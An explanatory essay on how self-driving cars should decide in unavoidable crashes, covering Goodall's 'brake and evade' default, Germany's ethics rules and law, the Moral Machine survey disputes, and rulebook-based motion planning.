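# Ethical rules for self-driving cars, their gaps, and braking as the default

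## The 2014 proposal: agreed rules, and braking where they fail

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Robotaxi companies in China and the United States ran about 8,000 of them in 2025, more than double the year before, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first worldwide safety regulations for these vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

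Some self-driving cars will crash, so someone has to decide beforehand how they should behave when a crash is imminent. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), the transportation researcher Noah Goodall proposed that developers program in a small set of ethical rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as that property damage is preferable to injury. If the rules do not cover a situation, if they conflict, or if the right action is uncertain, he wanted the vehicle to "brake and evade".

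### How the software drives

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* divides driving into steering, speeding up and slowing down, watching the surroundings, responding to what is there, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to others. Braking for a hazard that has just appeared happens over milliseconds, while choosing a lane or deciding to overtake takes seconds.

The software runs through these subtasks in a loop. It takes raw data from cameras, radar and often laser scanners, picks out objects and sorts them into types such as truck, cyclist or traffic cone. It then estimates where each moving object will be over the next few seconds. The estimate is a spread of probabilities, because nobody can be sure whether a woman at the kerb, for example, is about to step off it. The software then compares trajectories, which are paths over the next few seconds with a speed at each point,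 and selects the one that scores best on collision risk and on more ordinary matters like comfort and progress.

The car follows only the first fraction of that trajectory before the software plans again. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) explains that replanning frequently, with fresh observations of what other road users did, keeps uncertainty low for the actions the car carries out, even if predictions further ahead are poor.

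An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. Standardland's *ODD*, which gives the standard definition, includes two examples: a system for slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, and a vehicle that operates only in one defined area, by daylight, at no more than 25 mph. When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it seeks a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. This kind of stop can be gradual, unlike braking in the last second before an impact.

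### Why a perfect car can still crash

Goodall assumes near-perfect machines, so his argument does not depend on hardware failures or software bugs, though both occur. He does this to answer in advance the objection that better sensors and algorithms will make the subject irrelevant.

The key idea, the inevitable collision state, comes from robotics. Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* (2004) defines it as a state from which every trajectory open to the robot eventually ends in a collision. A car that is too close to a wall to stop and moving too fast to turn away is in such a state before it touches anything. The textbook section *The region of inevitable collision* shows that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. In an example from the same text, a car that has driven into a dead-end alley and cannot back out is not in an inevitable collision state,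 because it can stop and stay stopped.

A car that brakes early enough is always safe when the only obstacles are walls, but not in traffic. Goodall describes an automated vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on all sides, as a truck with a distracted driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about its surroundings and an instant reaction, the car can't avoid being hit. It is already stopped, so braking can't help, and at most it can shift position slightly to reduce the impact.

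A car cannot be certain of avoiding such situations. Fraichard explains in the research magazine *ERCIM News* that if it treated every place another road user might reach as occupied, those places would grow with each second of lookahead until they covered the whole road and left no safe trajectory. Designers therefore use probabilities, which allow the software to minimise the risk of collision but not to rule it out. Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee that designers can keep, which he calls passive motion safety. It requires the car to be at rest if a collision happens. Nobody would collide if every road user kept to this, but the car at the signal does so and is still hit by someone who does not.

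Road speeds make the problem worse. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, a companion chapter by Goodall (2014), says a passenger car needs three seconds to stop from 100 km/h and a loaded tractor trailer needs eight. To guarantee safety, a vehicle would have to predict accurately what everyone nearby will do during that time. Human drivers are hard to predict. Some approach a stopped queue at speed and move into the turn lane at the last moment, a manoeuvre called a flying pass. In sensor data, this looks identical to the moments before a rear-end collision. A car that took no chances would have to evade many of these each day, which Goodall calls impractical and dangerous. Banning human drivers would not eliminate unpredictable behaviour, since the United States had about 256,000 crashes with wildlife in 2000, along with 73,000 involving pedestrians and 51,000 involving cyclists.

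### A decision made months earlier

A human driver about to crash is panicking, can see only part of the scene and has a fraction of a second to react, so people forgive many mistakes. Goodall stresses that an automated vehicle is different because a programmer defined its response "ahead of time", possibly years before the crash. The software interprets the scene on the spot, but the logic for choosing an action has already been written. Its designers had time to think and could have consulted a lawyer. Their choice also works like a policy, because it applies to every car that runs the same software.

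Handing control back to a person at the critical moment does not help much. At 100 km/h, American highway design guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres to take in an unusual situation and react, which Goodall converts to 7 to 14 seconds. Many crashes happen with far less warning. He also cites a test-track study of partly automated cars in which a quarter of the participants started reading while the car drove, even with a researcher sitting beside them. A robotaxi may also have nobody on board who could take over.

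Goodall responds to the objection that crashes involving a real moral choice are too rare to worry about. He argues that ethics enters wherever somebody transfers risk from one person to another, which drivers do constantly, for example when they cross the centre line to give a cyclist more room. That seems right, and it shows that designers make ethical choices about ordinary driving, a broader conclusion than his proposal needs. But he doesn't show that crashes involving a real moral choice are common, and he offers no estimate of their frequency.

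### The bus on the bridge

His main example is dramatic all the same. He adapts it from the writer Gary Marcus. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. Goodall gives the software three options:

- **A.** Veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving one vehicle.
- **B.** Hit the bus head-on, which produces a moderate crash involving two.
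- **C.** Try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus swings back into its own lane, which is unlikely given how far it has drifted, nobody crashes. If it does not, the two vehicles collide with only part of their fronts overlapping, and this carries a greater risk of injury than a full head-on impact.

To choose, the software needs a way to compare a certain bad outcome with a gamble. Goodall suggests what he calls a primitive form of one:

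f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here X is the set of possible outcomes of one trajectory, x is a single outcome in that set, s(x) is a number for its severity, and P(x | X) is its probability if the software selects that trajectory. The formula multiplies each outcome's severity by its probability and adds the results. The software would then select the trajectory with the lowest total.

Goodall gives no figures, so these are invented. Suppose the crashes in A and B are certain, and that in C the bus has a 20% chance of correcting itself (severity zero) and an 80% chance of hitting the car. Suppose the harm to the car's occupants scores 100 points in A, 50 in B, and 60 in C if the bus hits the car. The remaining choice is how many points to add for the people on the bus.

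| Whose injuries count (invented figures) | Severity of the crash in A, B, C | f(A) | f(B) | f(C) | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car's occupants only | 100, 50, 60 | 100 | 50 | 48 | C, squeeze past |
| The car's occupants and a lone bus driver | 100, 60, 80 | 100 | 60 | 64 | B, hit the bus head-on |
| The car's occupants and a full bus | 100, 110, 180 | 100 | 110 | 144 | A, leave the bridge |

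Each row uses the same probabilities but leads to a different answer. In the top row, the car protects only its owner. Goodall thought manufacturers would have every incentive to build such a car, because few people would buy one that might put their family second. In the bottom row, the car drives its own occupants off a bridge. He asked whether it matters how many passengers the bus has, or whether they are children, and concluded that ethics as a field had not advanced far enough to settle the question.

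Better engineering can improve only the probabilities in the formula. With a 20% chance that the bus corrects itself, C beats B as long as the partial-overlap crash is less than 1.25 times as bad as the head-on one. If the sensors showed that the chance was really 50%, the threshold would rise to 2. But no sensor can measure how bad one crash is compared with another when different people get hurt in each. Somebody has to assign those numbers, putting death, injury and vehicle damage on a single scale. The formula also has no term for the software's confidence in its own estimates, which Goodall says the software should take into account.

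### The three phases

Goodall worries that software designed only to minimise harm would produce results that many people would find unfair, even if it used reasonable severities. Given a choice of two motorcyclists to hit, it would pick the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive. Goodall does not trust rules on their own either, since he expects any list to be incomplete. He proposes a mixture of the two, which he had already presented in July 2013 on a workshop poster, *Ethical Decision Making in Automated Vehicles During Unavoidable Crashes*. It has three phases, and developers would adopt each one as the technology became available.

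**Phase 1** needs only the technology of 2014. The system rewards behaviour that minimises overall damage, subject to rules that developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists have openly agreed on. This openness discourages carmakers from quietly building in too much self-protection. Goodall gives three sample rules: injuries are preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and the vehicle should prioritise protecting vulnerable road users. When the rules do not specify a behaviour, as when two trajectories would lead to similar injuries, the vehicle compares its options using a numerical safety metric. Goodall wants this metric to be independent of insurance industry standards, and suggests starting from the value-of-life estimates used in medicine, including in deciding who receives an organ transplant. As a last resort, the vehicle should brake and evade.

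**Phase 2** adds machine learning, using software that did not exist at the time of the proposal. People would score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes and near-crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and a neural network would learn from their scores. The Phase 1 rules would remain as boundaries, and learning would focus on situations they do not cover.

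**Phase 3** requires the system to explain its decisions in natural language. A neural network's output comes with no explanation, and nobody can ensure that a car won't repeat bad behavior without knowing what caused it. Goodall hoped that techniques for extracting readable rules from a trained network would provide these explanations, but acknowledged that the techniques were still at the research stage.

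### What the default leaves unexplained

Goodall describes his default in two sentences. He writes that no human-made set of rules is likely to cover every scenario, and that the vehicle should brake and evade in the scenarios left over. He gives no argument for this default over any other and does not mention it in his conclusions.

His default instruction was to "brake and evade", not just "brake", and elsewhere in the paper he notes that at highway speeds braking and swerving together often work better than braking alone. On the bridge, the car could brake and still hit the bus head-on, only more slowly. To evade the bus, it would have to go off the edge or try for the gap on the right, and choosing between those two is the problem the default was supposed to handle. An engineer could code the braking as it stands, but to code the evasion, the engineer would need to know which way to steer,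 and so who should bear the risk.

It is also unclear when the default applies. Goodall assigns the safety metric to cases where the rules do not specify a behaviour, and braking and evading to cases that the rules do not cover. These sound like the same cases. Read charitably, the metric breaks ties between options that the rules rank equally and the default handles whatever is left, but he does not say so. The default may also be only a stopgap, because in Phase 2 learned judgements would take over many of the situations in which a Phase 1 car would brake.

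The paper is about crashes, but its instruction to brake covers "any scenarios" outside the rules. Read literally, that includes a car that meets roadworks it cannot interpret when no collision is imminent. Braking would then stop the car in live traffic, and any argument for hitting the bus at a lower speed does not obviously apply here.

The proposal assumes that there are rules nearly everyone would accept and that braking is a good response when those rules fail. Both are large assumptions. Whether braking is a good response depends partly on why the rules fail, since a car that lacks facts is in a different position from one whose rules conflict. The proposal also needs agreed rules to begin with, and Goodall gives three samples without saying who agreed to them.

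## Which commitments are shared widely enough to become rules

Goodall's three sample rules treat death as worse than injury and injury as worse than property damage, and give priority to vulnerable road users. Goodall called such concepts "widely agreed upon", but he wanted professionals to settle them and gave the public no role.

The ranking of death, injury and property damage needs little defence, since hardly anyone would injure a pedestrian to avoid damaging a car. The rule about vulnerable road users is harder to defend because it concerns whose injuries matter most, and Goodall does not define who is vulnerable. Traffic engineers usually mean pedestrians, cyclists and others who have no vehicle body around them. But some people inside vehicles are also more likely to die than others. Goodall cites an analysis of collisions between identical vehicles, which found that a woman is 28%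 more likely to die than a man of similar age, and a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old. A car that protected the vulnerable in this sense would hit a young man rather than a woman or an older person. Goodall expected many people to be disturbed by a car that estimated the age and gender of nearby drivers to decide which one to hit, so he presumably had pedestrians and cyclists in mind.

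### What Germany wrote down

Germany's transport ministry appointed an ethics commission on automated and connected driving, which published 20 rules in June 2017. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Clarity for the Automated Vehicle Ethics Debate*, the rules make human safety the primary goal, and designers should concentrate on avoiding crashes altogether. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes some of the more specific rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life in a dilemma. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age. The Commission also held that people who help create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it. This would presumably stop a car from saving its passengers by hitting someone on the pavement.

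The Commission declined to write a complete rule for true dilemmas, in which the car must choose between one human life and another. It concluded that these situations are too complex and unpredictable to standardise in code or regulation. Instead, it wanted an independent or governmental body to study crashes in which a death was unavoidable and draw lessons from them.

In 2021, Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving put some of this into law, in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act. The Act covers vehicles that need no human driver inside their operational design domain. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, summarises what it demands of their accident-avoidance systems:

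1. The system must avoid and reduce harm.
2. If the car cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, the system must consider how important each is, with human life as the highest priority. (A legal interest is something the law protects, such as life, health or property.)
3. If the car cannot avoid harming one human life or another, the system must not weigh people further by their personal characteristics.

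Goodall's sample rules, the Commission's rules and the Act all require the car to reduce harm and put people first. Both German texts also ban sorting people by personal characteristics, a rule that is not among Goodall's samples. The Act's three duties do not single out vulnerable road users.

The texts differ on whether the number of people harmed should matter. Goodall's Phase 1 car minimises overall damage, so two deaths are worse than one. The Commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. The Act's duties do not mention numbers, although a court could read the duty to reduce harm as favouring fewer deaths.

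### The Moral Machine

A commission and a parliament can agree on rules that the public dislikes. Awad and colleagues argue that such rules would be useless, because people could refuse to buy the cars or to tolerate them on the road. The researchers launched the Moral Machine website in June 2016 to find out what people wanted.

The site shows visitors a car that is about to crash, for example because its brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer in each of 13 scenes per session. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes babies, doctors, homeless people and dogs. Nine factors vary between scenes: the characters' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and whether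 saving a group requires the car to swerve.

The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each scene varies several factors at once, so a single decision does not show which factor led to it. Awad and colleagues separated the factors with conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each one changes a group's chance of survival, averaged over all the others. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old, which means that people chose the young roughly three times in four.

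Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured people crossing legally and, to a lesser degree, women, the fit and people of high status. The preference for humans over animals matches the Commission's Rule 7, and the preference for saving more lives supports a policy the Commission left open. The preference for the young conflicts with Rule 9. Awad and colleagues warned regulators who follow that rule to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

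The preference for pedestrians over passengers was among the weakest of the nine, so these results give little support to Goodall's rule about vulnerable road users. They are also poor evidence against it. The main reason to protect pedestrians first is that they are at greater risk in a real crash, where passengers have seat belts, airbags and a steel shell. The Moral Machine removed this difference by making death certain for whichever group the visitor did not spare. Its scenes also involved only deaths, so they could not test whether people prefer injury to death or property damage to injury.

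Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios were unrealistic in making it certain who would die and who was a child or an adult. Participants also chose to take part, so the sample may not match any country's population. Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the results as decisive.

### When people can refuse to choose

The Moral Machine gave people no way to answer that a car should ignore a factor such as gender. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered. They recruited people in the United States and Britain, in samples that roughly matched each population, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed their attention checks. They asked a separate question about each of the Moral Machine's nine factors except the choice between humans and animals. One randomly assigned group had to choose whom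 a car should kill. The other could also answer that the car should treat both sides equally.

When respondents had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose the women. When another group could also choose to have the car treat both equally, 97.9% did. Random assignment made the groups comparable, so the added option almost certainly caused the difference.

The new option did not mention killing, which may have made it more attractive. Bigman and Gray therefore reworded it in a second study of 843 Americans from an online panel. It now said that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law.

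The share of participants who would save the person of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7% once equal treatment was an option. Hölzer takes these figures from Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair's book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). The 12.7% fits the second study, which had no forced-choice group, so the 79.7% probably comes from the first. If so, differences between the participants could explain some of the drop, but it is far too large for them to explain all of it. The gender result, which comes from a single experiment, shows the same pattern.

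In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues accepted that the way a question is asked affects the answer, but defended their own method. They pointed out that a visitor who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it in every scene, and that the preference for the young would have vanished if millions had done so. They also objected to the phrase "treat equally", because a car that indiscriminately kills children and elderly people treats them equally too. Bigman and Gray's rewording had reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

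They then reported their own unpublished data. After a session, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Among 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and the lawful stayed strong. The most common setting for gender and fitness was equal treatment. The slider settings clearly differed from the earlier choices only on status, where people favoured higher-status characters in the scenes but equal treatment on the slider. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's choices, which may have anchored some answers, but the pattern also held when the results for each factor were limited to people who had moved its slider.

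The case for ignoring gender, fitness and status is therefore solid, at least in these samples. Age is much less settled.

### The disputed 81.6%

The German texts do not decide whether a car should save the greater number, so it matters a good deal whether people want it to. Paulo and Kirchmair call the preference for saving the greater number perhaps the most important finding of their book. They cite Bigman and Gray for the claim that when people could choose equality, 17.9% did, while 81.6% still preferred to save as many lives as possible.

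Hölzer says the figures are reversed. He cites page 6 of the study's supplementary information, which he reads as showing that 81.6% in the second study preferred equal treatment and 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If he is right, the book loses one of its main empirical supports.

The published article and the reply to it fit Paulo and Kirchmair's version much better. Awad and colleagues, who compared the supplement's tables for the two studies, report that equal treatment was the most frequent answer to every question except whether to save many or few. They illustrate this with the first study's wording. But Bigman and Gray write that the second study differed substantially from the first only on lawfulness. If 81.6% had chosen equal treatment of many and few in the second study, the majority answer to that question would have flipped between the studies, a bigger difference than the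 one on lawfulness.

This is an inference from the text, and Hölzer cites the table of results itself, so a misprinted or misread column could still explain the disagreement. Readers should not rely heavily on the exact percentage until someone settles that. The Moral Machine's scenes and sliders also support the direction of the result. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* describes earlier surveys in which participants strongly agreed that it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its own passengers when this saved more lives overall.

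### From preferences to a rule: the example of age

Paulo and Kirchmair want public opinion to shape regulation without deciding it alone. They start from a method by Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice. It adapts an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. As Hölzer describes it, the method works like this:

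1. Researchers collect public preferences and filter out those that reflect bias or a badly designed question. Offering an option of equal treatment is one such safeguard.
2. They compare a proposed policy with the ethical theories that philosophers still regard as serious candidates after decades of criticism.
3. The policy gains support the more it matches the filtered preferences and the more it agrees with the theories.
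4. If the result is unclear, human rights act as a tie-breaker. This step is Paulo and Kirchmair's addition.

They chose human rights because these reflect a long-established international agreement on fundamental values, which countries reached through a long and difficult process.

The question of whether a car should consider age shows how the steps work together. Participants in the Moral Machine experiment strongly preferred saving the young, but 61.1% of those in Bigman and Gray's second study wanted the car to ignore age. Moral theories disagree as well. Kantian ethics forbids distinguishing between people by personal features, whereas a utilitarian would favour younger people, who on average have longer left to live. Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that the moral verdict is unclear and turn to human rights. The right to equality includes a duty not to discriminate, and most jurisdictions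 ban age discrimination. So the car should ignore age, as the German Commission had already decided.

Public opinion may be less evenly balanced than this suggests. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that "equal treatment" only rules out ways of deciding. If a car must hit either a man or a woman, ignoring gender does not determine which. They asked 102 people about rules that settle the choice without considering personal characteristics: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. In the answers about age, 41% favoured one of these rules and 59% favoured saving the child.

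| Survey | How a participant could decline to favour the young | Result for age |
|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine scenes | No explicit way | Roughly three choices in four for the young |
| Bigman and Gray, first study | "Treat equally" | 77.3% chose it |
| Bigman and Gray, second study | Decide whom to kill without considering age | 61.1% chose it |
| Paulo and colleagues | Stay on course, pick at random, or alternate | 41.2% of answers |

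Support for ignoring age falls as the option states more explicitly who dies and how. The samples also differ, and the last is small, so wording may not fully explain the drop. Still, anyone claiming that the public supports a ban on using age has to say which question they mean. Given the numbers in the bottom row, Paulo and Kirchmair's tie-breaker would have to overrule a majority as well as settle a tie.

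Hölzer, a Mercedes-Benz employee who wrote as a doctoral candidate, favours braking as the default in crashes. He finds human rights appealing as a tie-breaker but argues that they may exclude unacceptable options without determining which of the remaining ones to choose. For example, Paulo and colleagues studied staying on course, choosing at random and alternating, which all satisfy the ban on age discrimination but can kill different people. Their participants liked staying on course best, but human rights do not single it out.

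Hölzer also doubts that human rights add a separate reason. A Kantian already rejects discrimination by age, so appealing to a right against discrimination may count the same moral idea twice. Paulo and Kirchmair could reply that a legal agreement between states has an authority that a philosophical theory lacks. That is a fair point about legitimacy, but it makes the tie-breaker more of a legal test than a moral one. Hölzer's remaining objection is that Paulo and Kirchmair do not specify how to balance preferences against theories before the tie-breaker applies, so two regulators could follow the method and disagree about whether there was a tie.

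### From widely held to justified

A preference that people hold however the question is worded is still only a fact about what they think. Hölzer warns that drawing rules directly from such facts risks the is-ought fallacy, which is inferring what people should do from what they do or believe. Goodall made a similar point about software that learns from human drivers. A driver might push another car into oncoming traffic to save himself, and software that copied him would behave realistically but not ethically.

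Bigman and Gray imagine that the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars or that engineers should build them.

Awad and colleagues argue that regulators need to know what people think in order to explain an unpopular rule and prepare for the reaction. They do not claim that public opinion settles what is right. Their argument supports running surveys, but it is a weak reason to adopt whatever the majority prefers. A majority may also favour a rule whose harms fall on others. Older people would bear the risk of a rule that favours the young, and they were under-represented in Bigman and Gray's American sample, which had 328 people over 58 instead of the 467 the researchers had aimed for.

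Agreement counts for more when it comes from sources that could easily have disagreed. Utilitarians, Kantians, German lawmakers and visitors to the Moral Machine website can all accept that a car should hit a dog rather than a person, so the rule does not depend on any one of them being right. Saving the greater number has less support of this kind. Respondents in most surveys favour it, but the German Commission would not commit itself after nine months of work on its rules.

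Preferences also vary between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Even the preference for humans over pets, which looks like the safest rule, was much weaker in the Southern cluster.

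People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, possibly because they see traffic rules broken more often. Awad and colleagues think this difference limits how far other countries could adopt the German rule about people who have no part in creating a risk. In PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin describes a grey area of "judgement calls" that are neither right nor wrong.

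Most of these differences concern how strongly people hold a preference. Someone who weakly prefers humans to pets still ranks humans first, so people can agree on a simple ranking even if they disagree about precise weights. Paulo and Kirchmair suggest using regional human rights wherever the evidence about preferences is regional. Hölzer replies that ratifying a treaty does not guarantee that a country will interpret or apply it properly, and he asks whether carmakers would have to write different software for each country. He also notes that too few people in Africa took part in the Moral Machine for a distinct African cluster to emerge.

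### The rules that survive

These are the candidates, roughly from the most to the least widely shared.

| Rule | Who supports it | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid crashes and reduce harm | Goodall, the German Commission and section 1e | How to compare different harms, and who bears the remaining risk |
| Put people above animals and property | All three texts; on animals, also the Moral Machine | A tiny risk to a person against certain, heavy damage |
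| Prefer injury to death | Goodall; it also fits the priority for life in section 1e | Several crippling injuries against a small chance of one death |
| Ignore gender, fitness and social status | Both German texts and large majorities in Bigman and Gray's studies | Whom to hit instead |
| Ignore age | Both German texts; surveys conflict | Whom to hit instead |
| Save the greater number | Most surveys; the Commission leaves it open | Groups of equal size, and whether the car may kill a bystander to save several others |
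| Protect vulnerable road users first | Goodall; little support in surveys that assume certain death | Who is vulnerable, and how much extra risk passengers should accept |

A car can comply with the ban on using personal characteristics by not trying to detect them, and Hölzer points out that current systems cannot reliably recognise age, gender or status anyway. But small objects are harder for sensors to detect, which puts children at a disadvantage even though nobody programmed it. The systems also cannot always count the people in a group, so a car may lack the information it needs to follow a rule to save the greater number.

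Some gaps would remain even with perfect information. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. Staying on course would kill both, swerving left would kill only the child, and swerving right would kill only the mother. A rule to save the greater number requires the car to swerve but doesn't specify a direction, and a ban on using age rules out the most obvious reason for choosing one. The car could obey both rules by picking a side at random or by always swerving right, but always swerving right would kill the mother every time.

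## How ordered rules choose a path

A planner compares numbers, so an engineer has to turn each written rule from the last section into a calculation and decide which rule takes priority when two conflict. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving car company nuTonomy described a way to do both in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019).

### From a sentence to a score

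Censi and colleagues define a rule as a function that takes an outcome and returns a number for how badly that outcome breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes the car's own trajectory and the movements of everyone else on the road, so a score calculated in advance is only as accurate as the car's predictions.

The simplest function for a 45 km/h speed limit gives 0 to a car that stays below the limit and 1 to any other car. Censi and colleagues think this is not very useful, because a car sometimes has to break a rule for a good reason and should then break it as little as possible. They suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying those seconds by the highest excess speed. A car that does 50 km/h for four seconds scores 1, 4 and 20 on the three versions, and a car that does 65 km/h for four seconds scores 1, 4 and 80, so only the last version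 penalizes the faster car more.

For collisions with people, their example is the kinetic energy that the crash transfers to human bodies. A car with this rule avoids hitting anyone if it can, and otherwise slows down as much as possible. The function measures a physical quantity, but it contains ethical decisions. For example, if it adds up the energy over everyone the car hits, it gives weight to the number of victims, which the German Commission would not commit to.

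The software scores every outcome, however bad, so it can always look for the least bad option.

### Ranking the rules

A rulebook is a set of these rules with a pre-order, a kind of ranking that can be incomplete. A pre-order has to be consistent: if lane keeping ranks at least as high as comfort, and clearance ranks at least as high as lane keeping, then clearance ranks at least as high as comfort. But it can put several rules level, and it can leave some pairs unranked. Two rules are therefore related in one of three ways:

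- **Comparable:** one ranks above the other, as avoiding collisions ranks above staying in lane.
- **Equivalent:** they have the same rank.
- **Incomparable:** the rulebook does not rank them against each other.

The ranking of rules produces a ranking of trajectories. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if x makes up for each rule that it breaks more badly than y by doing better on some higher-ranked rule. In symbols, where r(x) is the score of x on rule r:

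x is at least as good as y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ ranked above r with r′(x) < r′(y).

If an engineer ranks all the rules in a single list, the software compares two trajectories on the top rule and uses the second rule only if they tie on the first. Alphabetical order works the same way, and mathematicians call this kind of ordering lexicographic.

### An obstacle beside a solid line

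This example is simplified from one by Censi and colleagues. A car approaches a parked van that blocks part of its lane. A solid line separates the lane from an empty one. The car has plenty of time to stop, so no collision is imminent. It has three options, and each breaks exactly one rule.

| Option | Clearance (keep your distance) | Lane keeping (do not cross the line) | Progress (do not get stuck) |
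|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past within the lane | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose clearance ranks above the other two rules. Squeezing past then loses to both alternatives, because it breaks the top rule and they don't. The choice between stopping and crossing depends on the rest of the ranking:

- **Progress above lane keeping:** the car crosses the line, because that breaks only the lowest rule.
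- **Lane keeping above progress:** the car stops, for the same reason.
- **Lane keeping and progress unranked:** the rules do not choose.

In the unranked case, stopping does worse than crossing on progress, so it can beat crossing only by doing better on a rule that ranks above progress. Clearance ranks above progress, but the two options tie on it. Stopping does better on lane keeping, but lane keeping does not rank above progress. Crossing cannot beat stopping either, because it does worse on lane keeping and its advantage on progress does not outrank that. Both options are therefore undominated, meaning no available option is better than either.

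Censi and colleagues do not regard this as a failure, because they want a rulebook to leave choices open where its writers do not mind what the car does. Developers are supposed to resolve the remaining ambiguities before the car drives, so that the planner has a complete ranking. If they do, somebody at the company decides whether the car stops or crosses, and the car never encounters an unranked pair.

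### Stopping by rule and stopping by default

When lane keeping ranks above progress, the car stops because its rules require it. When the two are unranked, the rules don't settle what to do, and a car with Goodall's default also stops. A passenger could not tell these stops apart, but they need different justifications. In the first case, somebody decided that not crossing a solid line matters more than getting past a van, and a critic can challenge that decision. In the second case, nobody made that decision, so the justification for stopping depends on the general argument for braking when the rules leave a gap.

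The default can also contradict the rules. In the original example, Censi and colleagues rank getting past the obstacle first, with clearance and lane keeping below it and unranked against each other. Squeezing past and crossing the line both rank above stopping, but neither ranks above the other. Because the rules do not settle the choice, Goodall's default applies and the car stops, even though stopping is the only option ranked below all the others.

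An engineer could prevent this by having the car default to braking only if no other option beats it. Goodall's proposal does not include this condition. With it, the car would also need a second default for cases like this one, where the rules have already rejected braking.

### Finding a path in time

Three options are easy to compare, but a real planner has to search a huge number of trajectories several times a second. Censi and colleagues did not address efficient planning in their paper. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), at Boston University and the self-driving company Motional, addressed it in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*. They require that for every pair of rules, either one outranks the other or the two rank equally, so any two trajectories are also either ranked or tied. An engineer who uses their method has to decide how lane keeping ranks against progress.

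Their method breaks low-ranked rules first:

1. The software looks for a way to drive that satisfies every rule.
2. If it finds none, it relaxes the lowest-ranked group of rules and tries again.
3. If that fails, it restores the lowest group and relaxes the next one up, and then relaxes both together. It continues upwards in this way.
4. It stops at the first combination that gives a drivable path. A relaxed rule still adds to the cost of a path, so the car breaks it as little as possible.

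The software never relaxes physical limits such as maximum braking. In the parked van example, it first finds no path that satisfies all three rules. It then relaxes either progress or lane keeping, whichever ranks lower, and finds the stop or the crossing on its second attempt.

In one example, Xiao and colleagues give lane keeping and the speed limit the same rank, then compare two trajectories by their worst score on either rule. A trajectory whose worst score is 0.35 beats one whose worst score is 0.40. The comparison works because every score lies between 0 and 1, so whoever sets those scales decides how far a car must cross the lane line for that to be as bad as driving 10 km/h over the limit.

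Xiao and colleagues also use the method to grade a drive after it has happened. A trajectory fails if the software can find a better one from the same starting point. They acknowledge that this could fail too many drives, because a trajectory fails even if the alternative is only slightly better. They suggest a "provisional pass" for such cases.

The number of attempts can double with each extra group of rules, so three groups need at most 8 attempts, but 12 could need 4,096. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by turning the ranking into a single reward. The car earns *a* points for satisfying the lowest-ranked rule, *a*² for the next, *a*³ for the one after that, and so on. If *a* is greater than 2, each rule is worth more than all the rules below it combined.

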